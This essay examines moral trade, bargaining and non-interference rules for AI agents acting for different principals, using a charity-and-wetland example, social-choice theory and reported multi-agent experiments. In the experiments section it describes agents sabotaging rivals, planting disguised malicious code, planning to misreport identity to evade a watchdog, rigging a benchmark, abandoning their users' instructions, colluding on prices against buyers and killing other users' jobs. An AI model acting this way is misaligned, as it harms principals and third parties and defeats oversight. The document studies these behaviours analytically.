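# Moral trade and bargaining as alternatives to non-interference between AI agents

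## Obstruction, separation and trade between agents that disagree

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with some independence, such as writing and running code, filling in forms, placing orders or negotiating. Most agents act for a person or organisation, called the agent's principal. Agents with different principals will often want different things, and so may agents whose training gave them different values. Their disagreement starts to matter when an action that helps one side harms the other. The two agents can then obstruct each other, keep to their own affairs and put up with the harm, or make a deal that both prefer. Moral trade and bargaining are ways of making such deals. Non-interference is simpler and often good enough, so the practical problem is to tell when a deal is worth the effort.

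Such encounters are becoming common. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes a new economic layer in which agents transact and coordinate at speeds and scales beyond direct human oversight. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) explains that even if every agent is aligned with its own user, the agents can still come into conflict when their users' interests diverge.

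### The charity and the wetland trust

Suppose a hunger charity farms land beside a river, and a wetland trust owns the marsh next to it. Each has an AI agent that manages its land and paperwork. The charity's agent can pump irrigation water from the river in summer. The extra harvest is worth 2 to the charity, but the trust loses 5 from the lower water level. The trust's agent can open an old flood bank. The new pools are worth 2 to the trust, but the charity loses 5 from the flooding. These figures measure how much each outcome matters to each party, and the analysis below does not require comparing the charity's units with the trust's. The parties conflict because they rank food and habitat differently, not because either is malicious.

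Both actions need a permit, so each agent can file formal objections to the other's plan. Filing them is a form of obstruction, which means spending resources to stop another agent's action. In this example, a full set of objections always succeeds and costs 4 in fees, expert reports and staff time. The table gives the charity's result and then the trust's, assuming each agent goes ahead with its own plan unless the other blocks it.

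| | Trust does not block | Trust blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Charity does not block** | −3, −3 | −5, −2 |
| **Charity blocks** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

The charity's agent does better by blocking the flood bank whatever the trust does, because it gives up 4 to avert a harm of 5. If the trust does not block the pumping, the charity gains 2 from it and ends at 2 − 4 = −2 by blocking the flood bank, or 2 − 5 = −3 by leaving it alone. If the trust does block, the charity gains nothing from pumping and ends at −4 or −5. The trust's agent faces the same payoffs, so both block and end at −4, although each would have ended at −3 if neither had blocked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move, whatever the other does, leaves both worse off than if neither had made it.

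A non-interference rule prevents this obstruction by having each agent decide only within its own jurisdiction, the set of decisions it may take without another's consent. The charity's agent has jurisdiction over the pump, and the trust's agent has jurisdiction over the flood bank. Both plans go ahead, nobody files, and each side ends at −3. Compared with obstruction this is a Pareto improvement, a change that at least one party prefers and no party to it opposes. Somebody has to uphold the rule, though, since either agent could still gain 1 by breaking it and filing. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. If the charity's agent ran on one such platform and the trust's on another, nobody could uphold the rule between them.

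The agents could also agree that both will refrain. The charity does not pump, the trust leaves the bank alone, and each side gets 0, minus the expense of making the agreement. The result is a wet marsh and dry fields, the same as under mutual obstruction, but neither side spends anything on objections.

Each party's gain from trade is how much better it judges the deal to be than its fallback, which is what it gets without a deal (the "disagreement point" in bargaining theory). Before costs, the gains are 3 for each party if the fallback is the boundary and 4 if it is a round of objections. This difference gives an agent a reason to make the fallback look worse than it is, a problem studied in the theory of threats.

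Hammond and colleagues use the word "conflict" for any outcome, between parties whose interests partly overlap, that falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. By that definition, the orderly boundary at −3 each is also a conflict, because 0 each was available. This kind of conflict is the easiest to miss, since both sides are following the rule and no dispute has been recorded.

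### The break-even test

Deals are not free. The costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms, checking performance and enforcing the result are transaction costs. Write *t* for these costs per party, *b* for the benefit an agent's own action brings its side, and *e* for the harm the other side's action does to it. Under the boundary each party gets *b* − *e*. Under a deal to refrain each gets −*t*. The deal is better when −*t* > *b* − *e*, or, rearranged:

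*t* < *e* − *b*

In the example, the limit is 5 − 2 = 3. A deal in which each side loses 1 leaves both at −1, which is better than the boundary. A deal in which each loses 3.5 is worse than the boundary but still better than a round of mutual objections, which leaves both at −4. Parties that would otherwise object to each other can therefore sensibly accept larger losses in a deal than parties with a dependable boundary should.

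*t* is easy to underestimate. It includes enforcement, because each side could gain 2 by quietly carrying out its own plan while the other kept its word. It also includes getting a message read. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each member of a group a separate AI assistant and had the assistants put together one shared food order or booking. One member had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Across 25 scenarios, that request was sent to the assistant that finalised the order in 94 to 99% of completed episodes, depending on the model, but that assistant had the message in view when finalising the order in only 47 to 67%. It honoured the request far less often when the message was not in view.

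Each party has to pass the test with its own numbers. If the charity's harvest were worth 6 instead of 2, the charity would be at +1 under the boundary and would refuse a plain exchange of restraint, while the trust, still at −3, would want one. The trust could persuade the charity with a payment worth more than 1 to the charity and less than 3 to the trust. Coasean bargaining, in which parties negotiate privately over who may do what, covers payments of this sort.

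If the original numbers are reversed, so that each action is worth 5 to its own side and harms the other by 2, the boundary gives each party 5 − 2 = +3. A deal to refrain gives each party 0 at best. Since *e* − *b* is −3, even a deal with no transaction cost would leave each side 3 worse off, and an agent that negotiated over every such spillover would waste its principal's money. Nobody needs to police the boundary either, since no sensible agent would spend 4 to avert a harm of 2.

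However, the price of obstruction is unlikely to stay at 4. According to mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), fewer people file planning objections than otherwise might, because the process takes time or expertise. Language models remove much of that barrier. Duck (2026), in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*, reports that developers already use AI to help draft planning statements and residents use it to generate objections. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in the volume or complexity of filings to AI. The cases include consultations on local plans in the United Kingdom, comments on environmental impact assessments in Germany and objections to property valuations in the Netherlands.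 The dataset cannot show how much of any surge AI caused, and some increases began before ChatGPT appeared, but government officials pointed to AI in 58 of the 84 cases.

An agent benefits from blocking another whenever the harm this prevents is greater than what the agent gives up to do it. The table below shows what each side gets if the amount an agent must give up to object successfully falls from 4 to 1.

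| | No rule, blocking costs 4 | No rule, blocking costs 1 | Non-interference rule | Deal to refrain, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit 2, harm 5** | −4 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| **Benefit 5, harm 2** | +3 (nobody blocks) | −1 | +3 | 0 |

With the original numbers, mutual obstruction is better than the boundary when objecting is easy, because the objections stop two actions that do more harm than good. A deal can then add at most 1 per side. With the reversed numbers, the same objections stop two worthwhile projects and leave each party 4 worse off than under the boundary. So an enforced non-interference rule becomes more valuable as obstruction gets easier, provided the actions it protects are mostly beneficial.

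Authorities can push back. Schmitz and colleagues mention that Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. In Germany and Japan, officials dismissed consultation responses in batches, so those objections no longer blocked anything.

### How agents behave when their goals are incompatible

The charity example assumes that agents will fight when they gain from it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what its Claude models did when their instructions clashed. The researchers started three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language. The software was on a fourth machine that all three could reach, and no copy knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs per model. The researchers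 based the experiment on behaviour they had seen in real deployments.

Every model tested got into what Anthropic calls a turf war. The agents quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose and began to sabotage them in turn. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust version of the software report itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog program would leave it alone.

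The endings differed widely between models. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, across models, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and no ill will. They then apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. General ability does not seem to explain the difference between models. Mythos-class models often locked their rivals out before making peace, and Anthropic treats willingness to cooperate as separate from skill at execution.

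These runs are good evidence that agents obstruct each other without anybody asking them to. They are weaker evidence about the choice between trade and separation, because the agents were fighting over a single program that only one of them could convert as instructed. The program could not be divided, so they could only fight, give up or come to terms. The agents in each run were also copies of one model, which presumably makes a truce easier to reach than between agents from different developers.

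In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test how well the software performed in each language and let the winner keep the codebase. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents gave way, abandoning their own users' instructions. Whether an agent may concede that much on its principal's behalf is a separate question from whether the agents can agree.

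Agents reach agreement easily enough when the loss falls on others. Anthropic also ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents competed as sellers with identical costs. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. This was a Pareto improvement among the sellers, but the buyers were not party to it. A communication channel does not guarantee cooperation, however. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

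Paliskara and colleagues tested agents on a resource that can be divided. Agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents that could not communicate achieved 7% of the best possible result, separate agents with a message channel achieved 30%, and a single agent serving everybody achieved 64%. Opus 5 agents never killed or shrank another user's job without consent. The GPT and Qwen agents did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, and episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, though the study does not establish that the interference caused the higher scores. The pattern still resembles the case above in which an agent gives up little by objecting. An agent gives up almost nothing by killing a rival's job, and on a tight budget doing so can free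 resources for work that matters more.

Agents sometimes separate their work without being told to. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together, groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 produced many conflicting changes that never made it into the shared code. At 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files and hardly touched anyone else's. This ended the conflicts, but also most of the collaboration. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while doing real work on shared files. The games were poor whichever model built them. All of these agents had the same goal, so they had nothing to bargain over.

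## What fixed jurisdictions achieve and where they fail both sides

The agents that avoided conflict by keeping to their own files had in effect given themselves jurisdictions. Human institutions do the same when hospitals give each patient a particular doctor, courts give each defendant an advocate, and states look after their own citizens first. This arrangement has a good moral justification and saves much negotiation, but it can leave everybody with an outcome they all like less than another available one. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that any rule that gives two people even one protected choice each will sometimes do this.

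### Assigned responsibility

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, argues that people fundamentally owe no more to their compatriots than to foreigners. He holds that everyone has the same general duties towards everyone else, and that special duties divide up those general duties so that someone is answerable for each task.

Suppose a swimmer is drowning in front of hundreds of people, none obviously better placed to help. If they all plunge in, they will get in one another's way and several may drown. If the beach has a lifeguard, the duty that everyone shared falls on the lifeguard, and the others do best to keep clear. Hospital patients likewise do better when each has one doctor than when every doctor divides their time equally among all the patients. Goodin attributes this partly to specialisation and partly to the limits on how much one person can know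 about many cases.

This argument supports making one agent answerable for each task, which is different from giving each principal a separate agent. Goodin's reasoning would support putting a single agent in charge of the shared computing budget described earlier, and that arrangement also worked best.

Assigned duties take all their moral force from general duties, so the general duties can override them. A poor lifeguard should lose the job, though not in the middle of a rescue, and bystanders should step in only if the incompetence is clear and serious. Somebody also needs back-up responsibility, or onlookers will stand idle while the lifeguard fails. A person without a protector becomes everybody's responsibility, and Goodin thinks it wrong for a state to press its own citizens' claims hard against people who have no advocate. A boundary of this kind is an administrative tool, so we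 can fairly judge it by how well it serves the people on both sides.

Boundaries also require little knowledge or trust. To respect the charity's jurisdiction, the wetland trust's agent only has to know who controls the pump. It doesn't need to know what the harvest is worth or believe the charity's agent's reports about it. Neither agent has to promise anything, and a log of who opened the flood bank is enough to check whether anyone broke the rule. If the agents later try to negotiate and fail, each side still controls what it did before, as long as both respect the boundary.

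The outcome depends on where the line is drawn, however. Goodin points out that under international law a state may dam a river that lies wholly within its territory, even if its own citizens downstream lose by it, but may not dam a river that crosses a border if that would disadvantage foreigners. Under a rule like the one for border rivers, the charity could not pump and the trust could not open its bank without the other's consent, so both would end at 0 instead of −3 without a deal. But if the benefits and harms were reversed, the same rule would leave each side at 0 instead of +3. Whoever draws the line therefore has to know roughly how large the benefits and harms are, which the agents themselves do not need to know once the line is in place.

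### Sen's theorem

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that the trouble goes deeper than badly drawn lines. His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that had been the object of an obscenity trial in London ten years earlier. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, explains their motives. Prude does not want to read the book, but the thought of Lewd enjoying it distresses him more. Lewd wants to read it, but would get even more pleasure from Prude's discomfort. They rank the three possible outcomes like this:

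| | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| **Lewd** | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Sen asks for a rule of social choice that meets three conditions. It must work whatever preferences people have. It must obey the Pareto principle, so if everybody prefers one outcome to another, society should not choose the second when the first is available. And it must give at least two people a minimal liberty, meaning that each person's preference settles which outcome is better for at least one pair of outcomes. The pair should differ only in something private to that person, such as whether he reads a book.

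Applying these conditions to the book gives three results:

1. Lewd has the right to decide whether Lewd reads. He would rather read than leave the book unread, so "Lewd reads" beats "nobody reads".
2. Prude has the right to decide whether Prude reads. He would rather not, so "nobody reads" beats "Prude reads".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" beats "Lewd reads".

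The results form a cycle. Every outcome loses to another one, so no choice satisfies all three conditions.

The proof also works for outcomes that have nothing to do with the book. Let one person decide between *x* and *y* and another between *z* and *w*, where all four outcomes are different. Suppose the first person ranks them *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, and the second ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Then *x* beats *y* because the first person decides between them, *y* beats *z* because both people prefer it, *z* beats *w* because the second person decides between them, and *w* beats *x* because both people prefer it, which is again a cycle. If the two pairs share one outcome, the cycle has three steps, as with the book. If the pairs are the same, the two people can directly contradict each other.

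The charity and the trust face the same cycle. The charity has the right to pump, and when the flood bank is closed, it prefers pumping (+2) to not pumping (0). The trust has the right to open the bank, and when the pump is running, it prefers opening the bank (−3) to leaving it shut (−5). Yet both sides prefer the outcome where neither acts (0 each) to the one where both do (−3 each). A non-interference rule resolves the cycle by keeping both rights and giving up the Pareto principle.

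### Loyal parents

Derek Parfit described a similar failure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one case, two parents who cannot communicate can each save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Each parent protects their own child best by saving that child from the lesser harm, whatever the other parent does. But if both do this, both children suffer the greater harm.

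To compare this with the wetland, let the smaller harm be 2 and the greater harm 5. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, gives a version of Sen's example that also fits, in which Prude and Lewd each own a copy of the book and each decides only whether to read his own. The table shows the four possible results from one party's point of view in each story. "Holding back" means leaving the pump off, saving the other parent's child, or, for Prude, reading a book he dislikes.

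| | Charity | One parent's child | Prude's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the other side holds back** | +2 | 0 | First (neither reads) |
| **Both hold back** | 0 | −2 | Second (only Prude reads) |
| **Neither holds back** | −3 | −5 | Third (only Lewd reads) |
| **Only this side holds back** | −5 | −7 | Last (both read) |

The order is the same in every column, and each of the child's figures is the charity's figure minus 2. All three stories are prisoner's dilemmas that end in the third row, although the second row was available.

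Parfit's parents succeed in doing what common-sense morality tells parents to do, and each child is worse off as a result, though neither parent is selfish. An agent's loyalty to its principal can have the same effect, so making agents more loyal would not remove the problem. Goodin's model lets a parent depart from the assigned duty when the assignment serves the children badly, but permission is not enough here. A parent who helps the other's child without getting the same help in return leaves their own child at −7, so each parent needs some assurance that the other will also help.

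### Rights as limits on action

Robert Nozick replied to Sen in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights do not belong in a ranking of outcomes. People fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and society chooses only among the possibilities that remain. If Nozick has a right to live in Massachusetts and chooses to live there, nobody should rank the outcomes in which he lives in New York. Sugden (1985) also argues in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading account of liberty. Sugden, Suzumura and others turned Nozick's idea into a formal theory in which a right consists of a list of actions a person may choose from and everyone else's duty not to prevent the choice.

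This is close to how operators already give permissions to software, and it suits agents better than Sen's definition does, partly because it keeps rights consistent. Sen's definition gives each person only one protected pair of outcomes, but the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that if everybody has such a right over all their private choices, the rights can contradict one another even without the Pareto principle. For example, two agents might each choose whether to run a nightly job at one o'clock or at two. The first wants both jobs to run at the same hour, and the second wants them at different hours. Whatever the schedule, one of the agents would prefer to change its own hour, and Sen's kind of right would entitle it to do so. Suzumura calls this kind of cycle in a set of rights a critical loop, and proves that rights of Sen's kind are always compatible with one another if and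 only if there is no such loop. Under Nozick's kind of right, each agent picks its own hour, and although one of them will dislike the result, nobody has violated its right.

The other reason is that Nozick's kind of right is easier to check. Suzumura describes a case where Prude, who cannot know what Lewd will do, plays it safe by leaving his copy shut. Lewd reads his, and Prude would then rather have read too. The result violates Prude's liberty by Sen's definition, although nobody stopped him from doing anything. An overseer would have to know Prude's preferences about every combination of choices to detect such a violation, but could enforce Nozick's version by knowing only whether somebody blocked him.

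Nozick's reply removes the contradiction but not the loss. With two copies of the book, Prude is free to refuse and Lewd is free to read, but both would rather Prude read it and Lewd did not. Suzumura concludes that Sen's problem survives under almost any plausible idea of rights. A more recent theorem by the philosopher Hun Chung, summarised by Mapping Ignorance, shows that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle when people conceptualise the same events differently. Some had hoped that allowing for these differences would soften the paradox. The result matters for agents built by different developers, which may well describe the same action in different terms.

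The parties' consent to a boundary does not guarantee a good result either. Suzumura imagines two people choosing between a system that lets each pick his own religion and one in which society picks a common religion for both. Under either system, each decides for himself whether to read a certain book. One cares only about outcomes, and the other cares above all that people choose their faith freely. Both prefer the freer system. But under it, when each makes his own best choice about the book, they end up with a result that both like less than another they could have had.

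*Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) finds that these conflicts will be rare and the losses small if all members of a community agree to the rights in a constitution and its writers chose the right actions to protect. That choice may be harder to get right for agents than for citizens, because the people who set an agent's permissions have to guess which of its actions will affect others, often before anybody has seen the agents work side by side.

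### Waiving rights and exchanging them

If each party keeps its right but can decline to use it, the loss is no longer inevitable. Gibbard worked out such a rule, building on the old idea that a person may use his rights or bargain them away. Under his rule, a person gives up his right to choose *x* over *y* if, after he used it, the others could bring about something he likes no better than *y*, either by using their own rights or by following a preference that everybody shares.

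If there is a single copy of the book and Prude insists that nobody read it, Lewd will use his own right and read it. Prude would rather read it himself, so he waives his right. Lewd keeps his, because using it cannot leave him worse off than an unread book, his worst outcome. Lewd's right then rules out "nobody reads", the Pareto principle rules out "Lewd reads", and Prude reads the book.

On the marsh, the charity waives its right to pump while the bank is closed, because the trust would respond by opening the bank and the charity would drop from 0 to −3. The charity keeps its right to pump if the bank is open. The trust is in the same position. That leaves only the outcome in which both hold back, so Gibbard's rule reaches the same result as the deal to refrain.

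Gibbard proved that his rule is compatible with the Pareto principle whatever people's preferences are. The rule uses everybody's rankings to determine who would be wise to waive a right, and treats them as having waived it whether or not they agreed to. Applying it to agents would require both sides' full rankings, honestly reported, which a boundary doesn't require. The result also depends on the exact condition for waiving a right. Jerry Kelly proposed a seemingly small improvement, under which people waive a right only if using it could leave them strictly worse off, but Suzumura proved that no rule able to handle every set of preferences can satisfy Kelly's version.

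Alon Harel and Shmuel Nitzan (1987) let people trade their rights instead. Prude cares more about stopping Lewd from reading than about avoiding the book himself, in the sense that he ranks "Prude reads" between the other two outcomes. Lewd cares more about getting Prude to read than about reading the book himself. They therefore swap rights, and Prude decides that Lewd won't read while Lewd decides that Prude will. The cycle disappears, and both get an outcome they prefer to "Lewd reads".

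Suzumura objects that the swap is paternalistic, because a liberal thinks that Lewd should decide what Lewd reads, and after the swap Prude decides it by Prude's standards. Suzumura also objects that Harel and Nitzan's scheme can create a critical loop where there was none, because it lets people trade individual outcomes and so build new pairs to decide between. In Suzumura's example, one person decides between *x* and *y* and between *v* and *z*, while the other decides between *v* and *x* and between *w* and *z*. These pairs form an open chain. After the two people trade *y* for *z*, the first decides between *x* and *z* and between *v* and *z*, and the second still decides between *v* and *x*. Those three pairs form a loop, so for some preferences no outcome respects everybody's rights.

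The objection about paternalism has much less force when the agents are software. Suppose the charity's agent gives the trust's agent control of the pump and gets control of the flood bank in return. The trust leaves the pump off, the charity leaves the bank shut, and both end at 0. Presumably neither agent loses any liberty. The swap also has an advantage over a pair of promises, because neither agent can secretly carry out its own plan. The risk falls on the principals. In a drought, the charity might badly need water while the trust controls the supply. And if the charity's agent had traded away a decision the charity's staff would want to make themselves, such as which families get food first, Suzumura's complaint would apply in full, since outsiders would be running part of the charity by their own standards.

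The logical objection applies to software as much as to people, but agents can avoid it simply by trading control over whole actions, like running the pump, rather than rights over outcomes. Each action then still has exactly one agent in charge of it, so no loop can arise.

Pedro Schwartz, in an essay for Econlib, prefers ordinary property. If Lewd owns the only copy, he can sell it unread to Prude, who locks it away. Lewd ranks an unread book last, but a high enough price makes up for it. Sen's three outcomes did not include such a sale, and nobody has to read under supervision. It works because there is only one copy to lock up. The example also assumes that the right to read is for sale, and which rights should be for sale is a question for Coasean bargaining.

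### Enforcing a contract over private conduct

Prude and Lewd might also sign a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Each would be tempted to break it, Prude by turning the pages without reading and Lewd by borrowing a copy. In later defences of his theorem, Sen objected that such a contract is hard to enforce without intruding on the liberty that the rights were meant to protect, since somebody would have to watch what they read in private.

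The pump and the flood bank could be monitored without prying into anybody's private life. A water meter and a gauge on the bank would show whether each side was keeping its word, though they would add to the transaction costs. The same is true of much of what software agents do, since orders, filings and changes to shared code leave records anyway.

The objection applies again when checking the agent means looking into the principal's affairs. An agent that manages a person's correspondence may hold medical letters, passwords and family quarrels in its working files. Whether an AI agent has any interest in privacy of its own is an open question, but the person plainly does. So agents have good reason to prefer deals that others can verify from outside, such as deals about the water level, to deals that others can verify only by opening an agent's memory. A promise about what the principal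 will do at home is as awkward to enforce as Prude's promise to read.

Sen would rather limit the Pareto principle, because he thinks people with liberal values will not want all their preferences to count. In the formal version that Suzumura sets out, a liberal keeps his preferences about his own protected choices but drops any others that are incompatible with everybody else's preferences about theirs. If Prude is a liberal in this sense, he withdraws his preference for "Prude reads" over "Lewd reads". The limited Pareto principle then no longer rules out "Lewd reads", and Lewd reads the book. If the rights contain no critical loop, one such person is enough to make them compatible with the limited Pareto principle, whatever everyone's preferences are.

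Withdrawing the claim seems right for Prude, whose complaint is about what somebody else enjoys in private. It is a poor answer for the charity, whose agent would be accepting a result of −3 and treating an objection to a flooded crop as meddling. A developer who wanted agents to get along could easily train them to disregard all of each other's choices, but this would hide losses that both principals would pay to avoid.

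The trust's position is harder to classify, because it loses no income when the marsh dries out and objects only because it thinks the marsh matters. Chang argues that a liberal society should give no weight to such views when it decides what to impose on other people, but should let people act on them in their own choices. He would therefore keep the Pareto principle for all preferences, including moral and even meddlesome ones, and make rights alienable, so that their holders can give them up. He thinks principles of fairness apply only when people's preferences conflict and somebody wants to invoke them. The charity can still insist on its right to pump if the trust offers it nothing. But if both would rather hold back, neither has any reason to insist on its rights, so keeping them to the boundary would protect nobody.

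## Moral trade between agents with different values

The charity and the wetland trust both want to improve the world, but they disagree about what would improve it. They can still trade, and their disagreement makes the trade worthwhile. The philosopher Toby Ord named this practice in *Moral Trade* (2015) and defined it as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. Victoria cares about poverty too, but much less than about animals, and has been giving about $100 a year to fight it. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and that Victoria will give 1% of her income to poverty charities. By making a small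 sacrifice, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year sent to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum.

A non-interference rule would have left Paul and Victoria where they began, since it treats Paul's diet and Victoria's giving as their own business. The deal requires more of them than the rule would, because each must trust that the other will do what they promised (factual trust) and would not have done it anyway (counterfactual trust).

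Ord calls a moral trade pure if both parties see the result as morally better, and mixed if only one does. Victoria and Paul's deal is pure, although each makes a small personal sacrifice. If Victoria paid a stranger to give up meat, the trade would be mixed, because the stranger would gain only money. The wetland trust's agent would also be making a mixed trade if it paid a commercial farm to pump less water.

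Some deals between people with different morals are ordinary trade. If the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign, they do it because they need different things, and they could do the same if they agreed about everything. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc defines moral trade more narrowly. He imagines a Jewish and a Christian colleague who swap shifts so that each can keep their holy days. Neither minds what the other does on those days, so Pelc calls this conventional trade too. In a moral trade, each party would rather the other shared its values. Two AI agents that swap hours on a server benefit from wanting different hours, but the charity's agent would be better off if the trust came to care about the harvest, so a deal is its second choice.

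Swaps like Victoria and Paul's are easiest when each party cares intensely about its own issue and hardly at all about the other's. In Pelc's example, a vegetarian agrees to avoid proprietary software for a year while an open-source software campaigner avoids meat. Many AI agents are instructed to do one narrow task, so they should often be able to help each other at little loss to themselves.

### Gifts that cancel out

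People can trade even on an issue where they want opposite things. In Ord's second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity that opposes a bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity that supports it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will cancel out. Both also think well of Oxfam, and each would rather see $2,000 go there than $1,000 go to each side, so they redirect the money.

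Rebecca and Christopher were obstructing each other, much like two agents filing objections. Each was acting within their own jurisdiction, so a boundary between them would have let the waste continue.

The deal can work even if the sums are unequal. If the gun-control charity were twice as effective and Christopher planned to give half as much as Rebecca, their gifts would still cancel out. If the charities were equally effective and Christopher planned to give $10,000, he and Rebecca could redirect $1,000 each. His remaining $9,000 would give gun control the same lead it would have had without the deal.

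The two donors can still trade if they disagree about which charity is more effective. Suppose each believes that their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca then thinks Christopher's $1,000 undoes only $500 of her gift, so to her the two gifts together are worth $500 to her side. If they trade, Oxfam gets $2,000 instead. She should accept if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign. Christopher can reason the same way.

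Ord's calculation extends to any such disagreement. Let each donor believe that their own side is *k* times as effective as the other, and let *v* be the value of a dollar to Oxfam as a fraction of a dollar to the donor's own campaign. Without a deal, the donor expects a net benefit of 1,000(1 − 1/*k*). The deal is worth 2,000*v*, so it is better when

*v* > ½(1 − 1/*k*)

When *k* is 1, any positive value for Oxfam is enough. However large *k* gets, the threshold never rises above one half. Even a donor who thinks the other side's money is wasted should accept if Oxfam is more than half as good as the campaign, because for each dollar the donor redirects to Oxfam, the other side redirects one too.

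The deal needs a third cause that both sides value. An agent instructed to care only about the bill would set *v* to zero, and would refuse the deal if it thought its own side was even slightly more effective. So narrow instructions make this deal harder, although they help with swaps like the vegetarian's. The third cause must also outweigh any benefits that both sides see in the fight itself, such as a better-informed public.

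Ord suggests a market for such deals, in which a donor might offer up to $6,000 to one charity but agree to cancel each dollar if 80 cents pledged to an opposing charity is also cancelled. A program could match these offers automatically, as stock exchanges match orders to buy and sell. Ord thinks a first attempt should keep to one-to-one exchanges because varied offers add complexity, but AI agents could presumably handle it.

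### The same theory with different loyalties

Two people can accept the same moral theory and still have reason to trade. Ord imagines Mary and Susan, who both believe that people owe special care to their own families. This shared belief gives them duties to different families, which Ord counts as a moral difference.

AI agents loyal to different principals are in the same position as Mary and Susan, even if they are copies of one model. Agents would therefore still have plenty to trade if they all had the same values. Parfit's parents, who share a morality, could likewise agree to save each other's children.

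A loyal agent also has to keep its principal's values separate from any values of its own. If training had left Paul's AI agent caring about animals, it would value the vegetarian half of the deal in itself and might ask too little of Victoria in return.

### Lotteries and side payments

Sometimes every joint plan leaves one of the parties worse off than the fallback. Ord describes two people who would normally spend Sunday afternoon on separate projects that reflect their different moral views. They would achieve much more by working together, but each thinks the other's project is less valuable than their own. The table gives numbers for this example.

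| | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| **Work apart** | 4 | 4 |
| **Both join the first party's project** | 9 | 3 |
| **Both join the second party's project** | 3 | 9 |
| **Toss a fair coin for the project** | 6 on average | 6 on average |
| **Join one project and make a side payment** | 7 | 7 |

Whoever gives up their own project gets 3 instead of 4, so neither will join the other without getting something in return. If the same choice comes up every week, they can take turns and average 6 each. If it comes up only once, they can toss a coin, which gives each an even chance of 9 or 3.

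The coin need not be fair. If the first party's project wins with probability *p*, the first party expects 3 + 6*p* and the second expects 9 − 6*p*. Both expect more than the 4 they would get by working alone whenever *p* is between 1/6 and 5/6, so they can bargain over any value in that range. This assumes that both parties judge a gamble by its average result and that the loser keeps the deal, even though after the toss the loser would rather work alone for 4 than help for 3.

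A side payment avoids the gamble. In Ord's version, one person moves some of their charitable donations to a charity that the other prefers, which keeps the trade purely moral. Suppose that for each $1,000 moved from the first party's favourite charity to the second's, the first party loses 1 unit of value and the second gains 2. If both join the first party's project and the first party moves $2,000, the first party ends up with 9 − 2 = 7 and the second with 3 + 4 = 7.

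If the first party instead loses 2 from the move and the second gains only 1, they should join the second party's project and send $2,000 in the opposite direction, which again leaves each with 7. The payment does no better than the coin flip only when one party's loss exactly equals the other's gain, and even then it spares both the risk of ending at 3. Ord expects side payments to beat lotteries in general, unless the value of each extra dollar changes sharply as the payment grows.

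### Moral views that resist trade

Some moral theories contain side constraints, which forbid certain acts even when those acts would produce a better result. A party cannot offer an act that its constraints forbid as part of a trade, but none of Ord's main examples involves such an act. Constraints against lying and breaking promises also make a party easier to trade with. Under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, a party should break an unenforceable bargain if its reputation would not suffer.

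Constraints can also encourage more worrying trades. Ord mentions someone who thinks they must not lie, even to prevent suffering, but may persuade someone else to lie. Similarly, an AI agent that will not deceive officials might pay a less scrupulous agent to do it. Developers who want such a constraint to hold would have to extend it to acts the agent pays others to perform.

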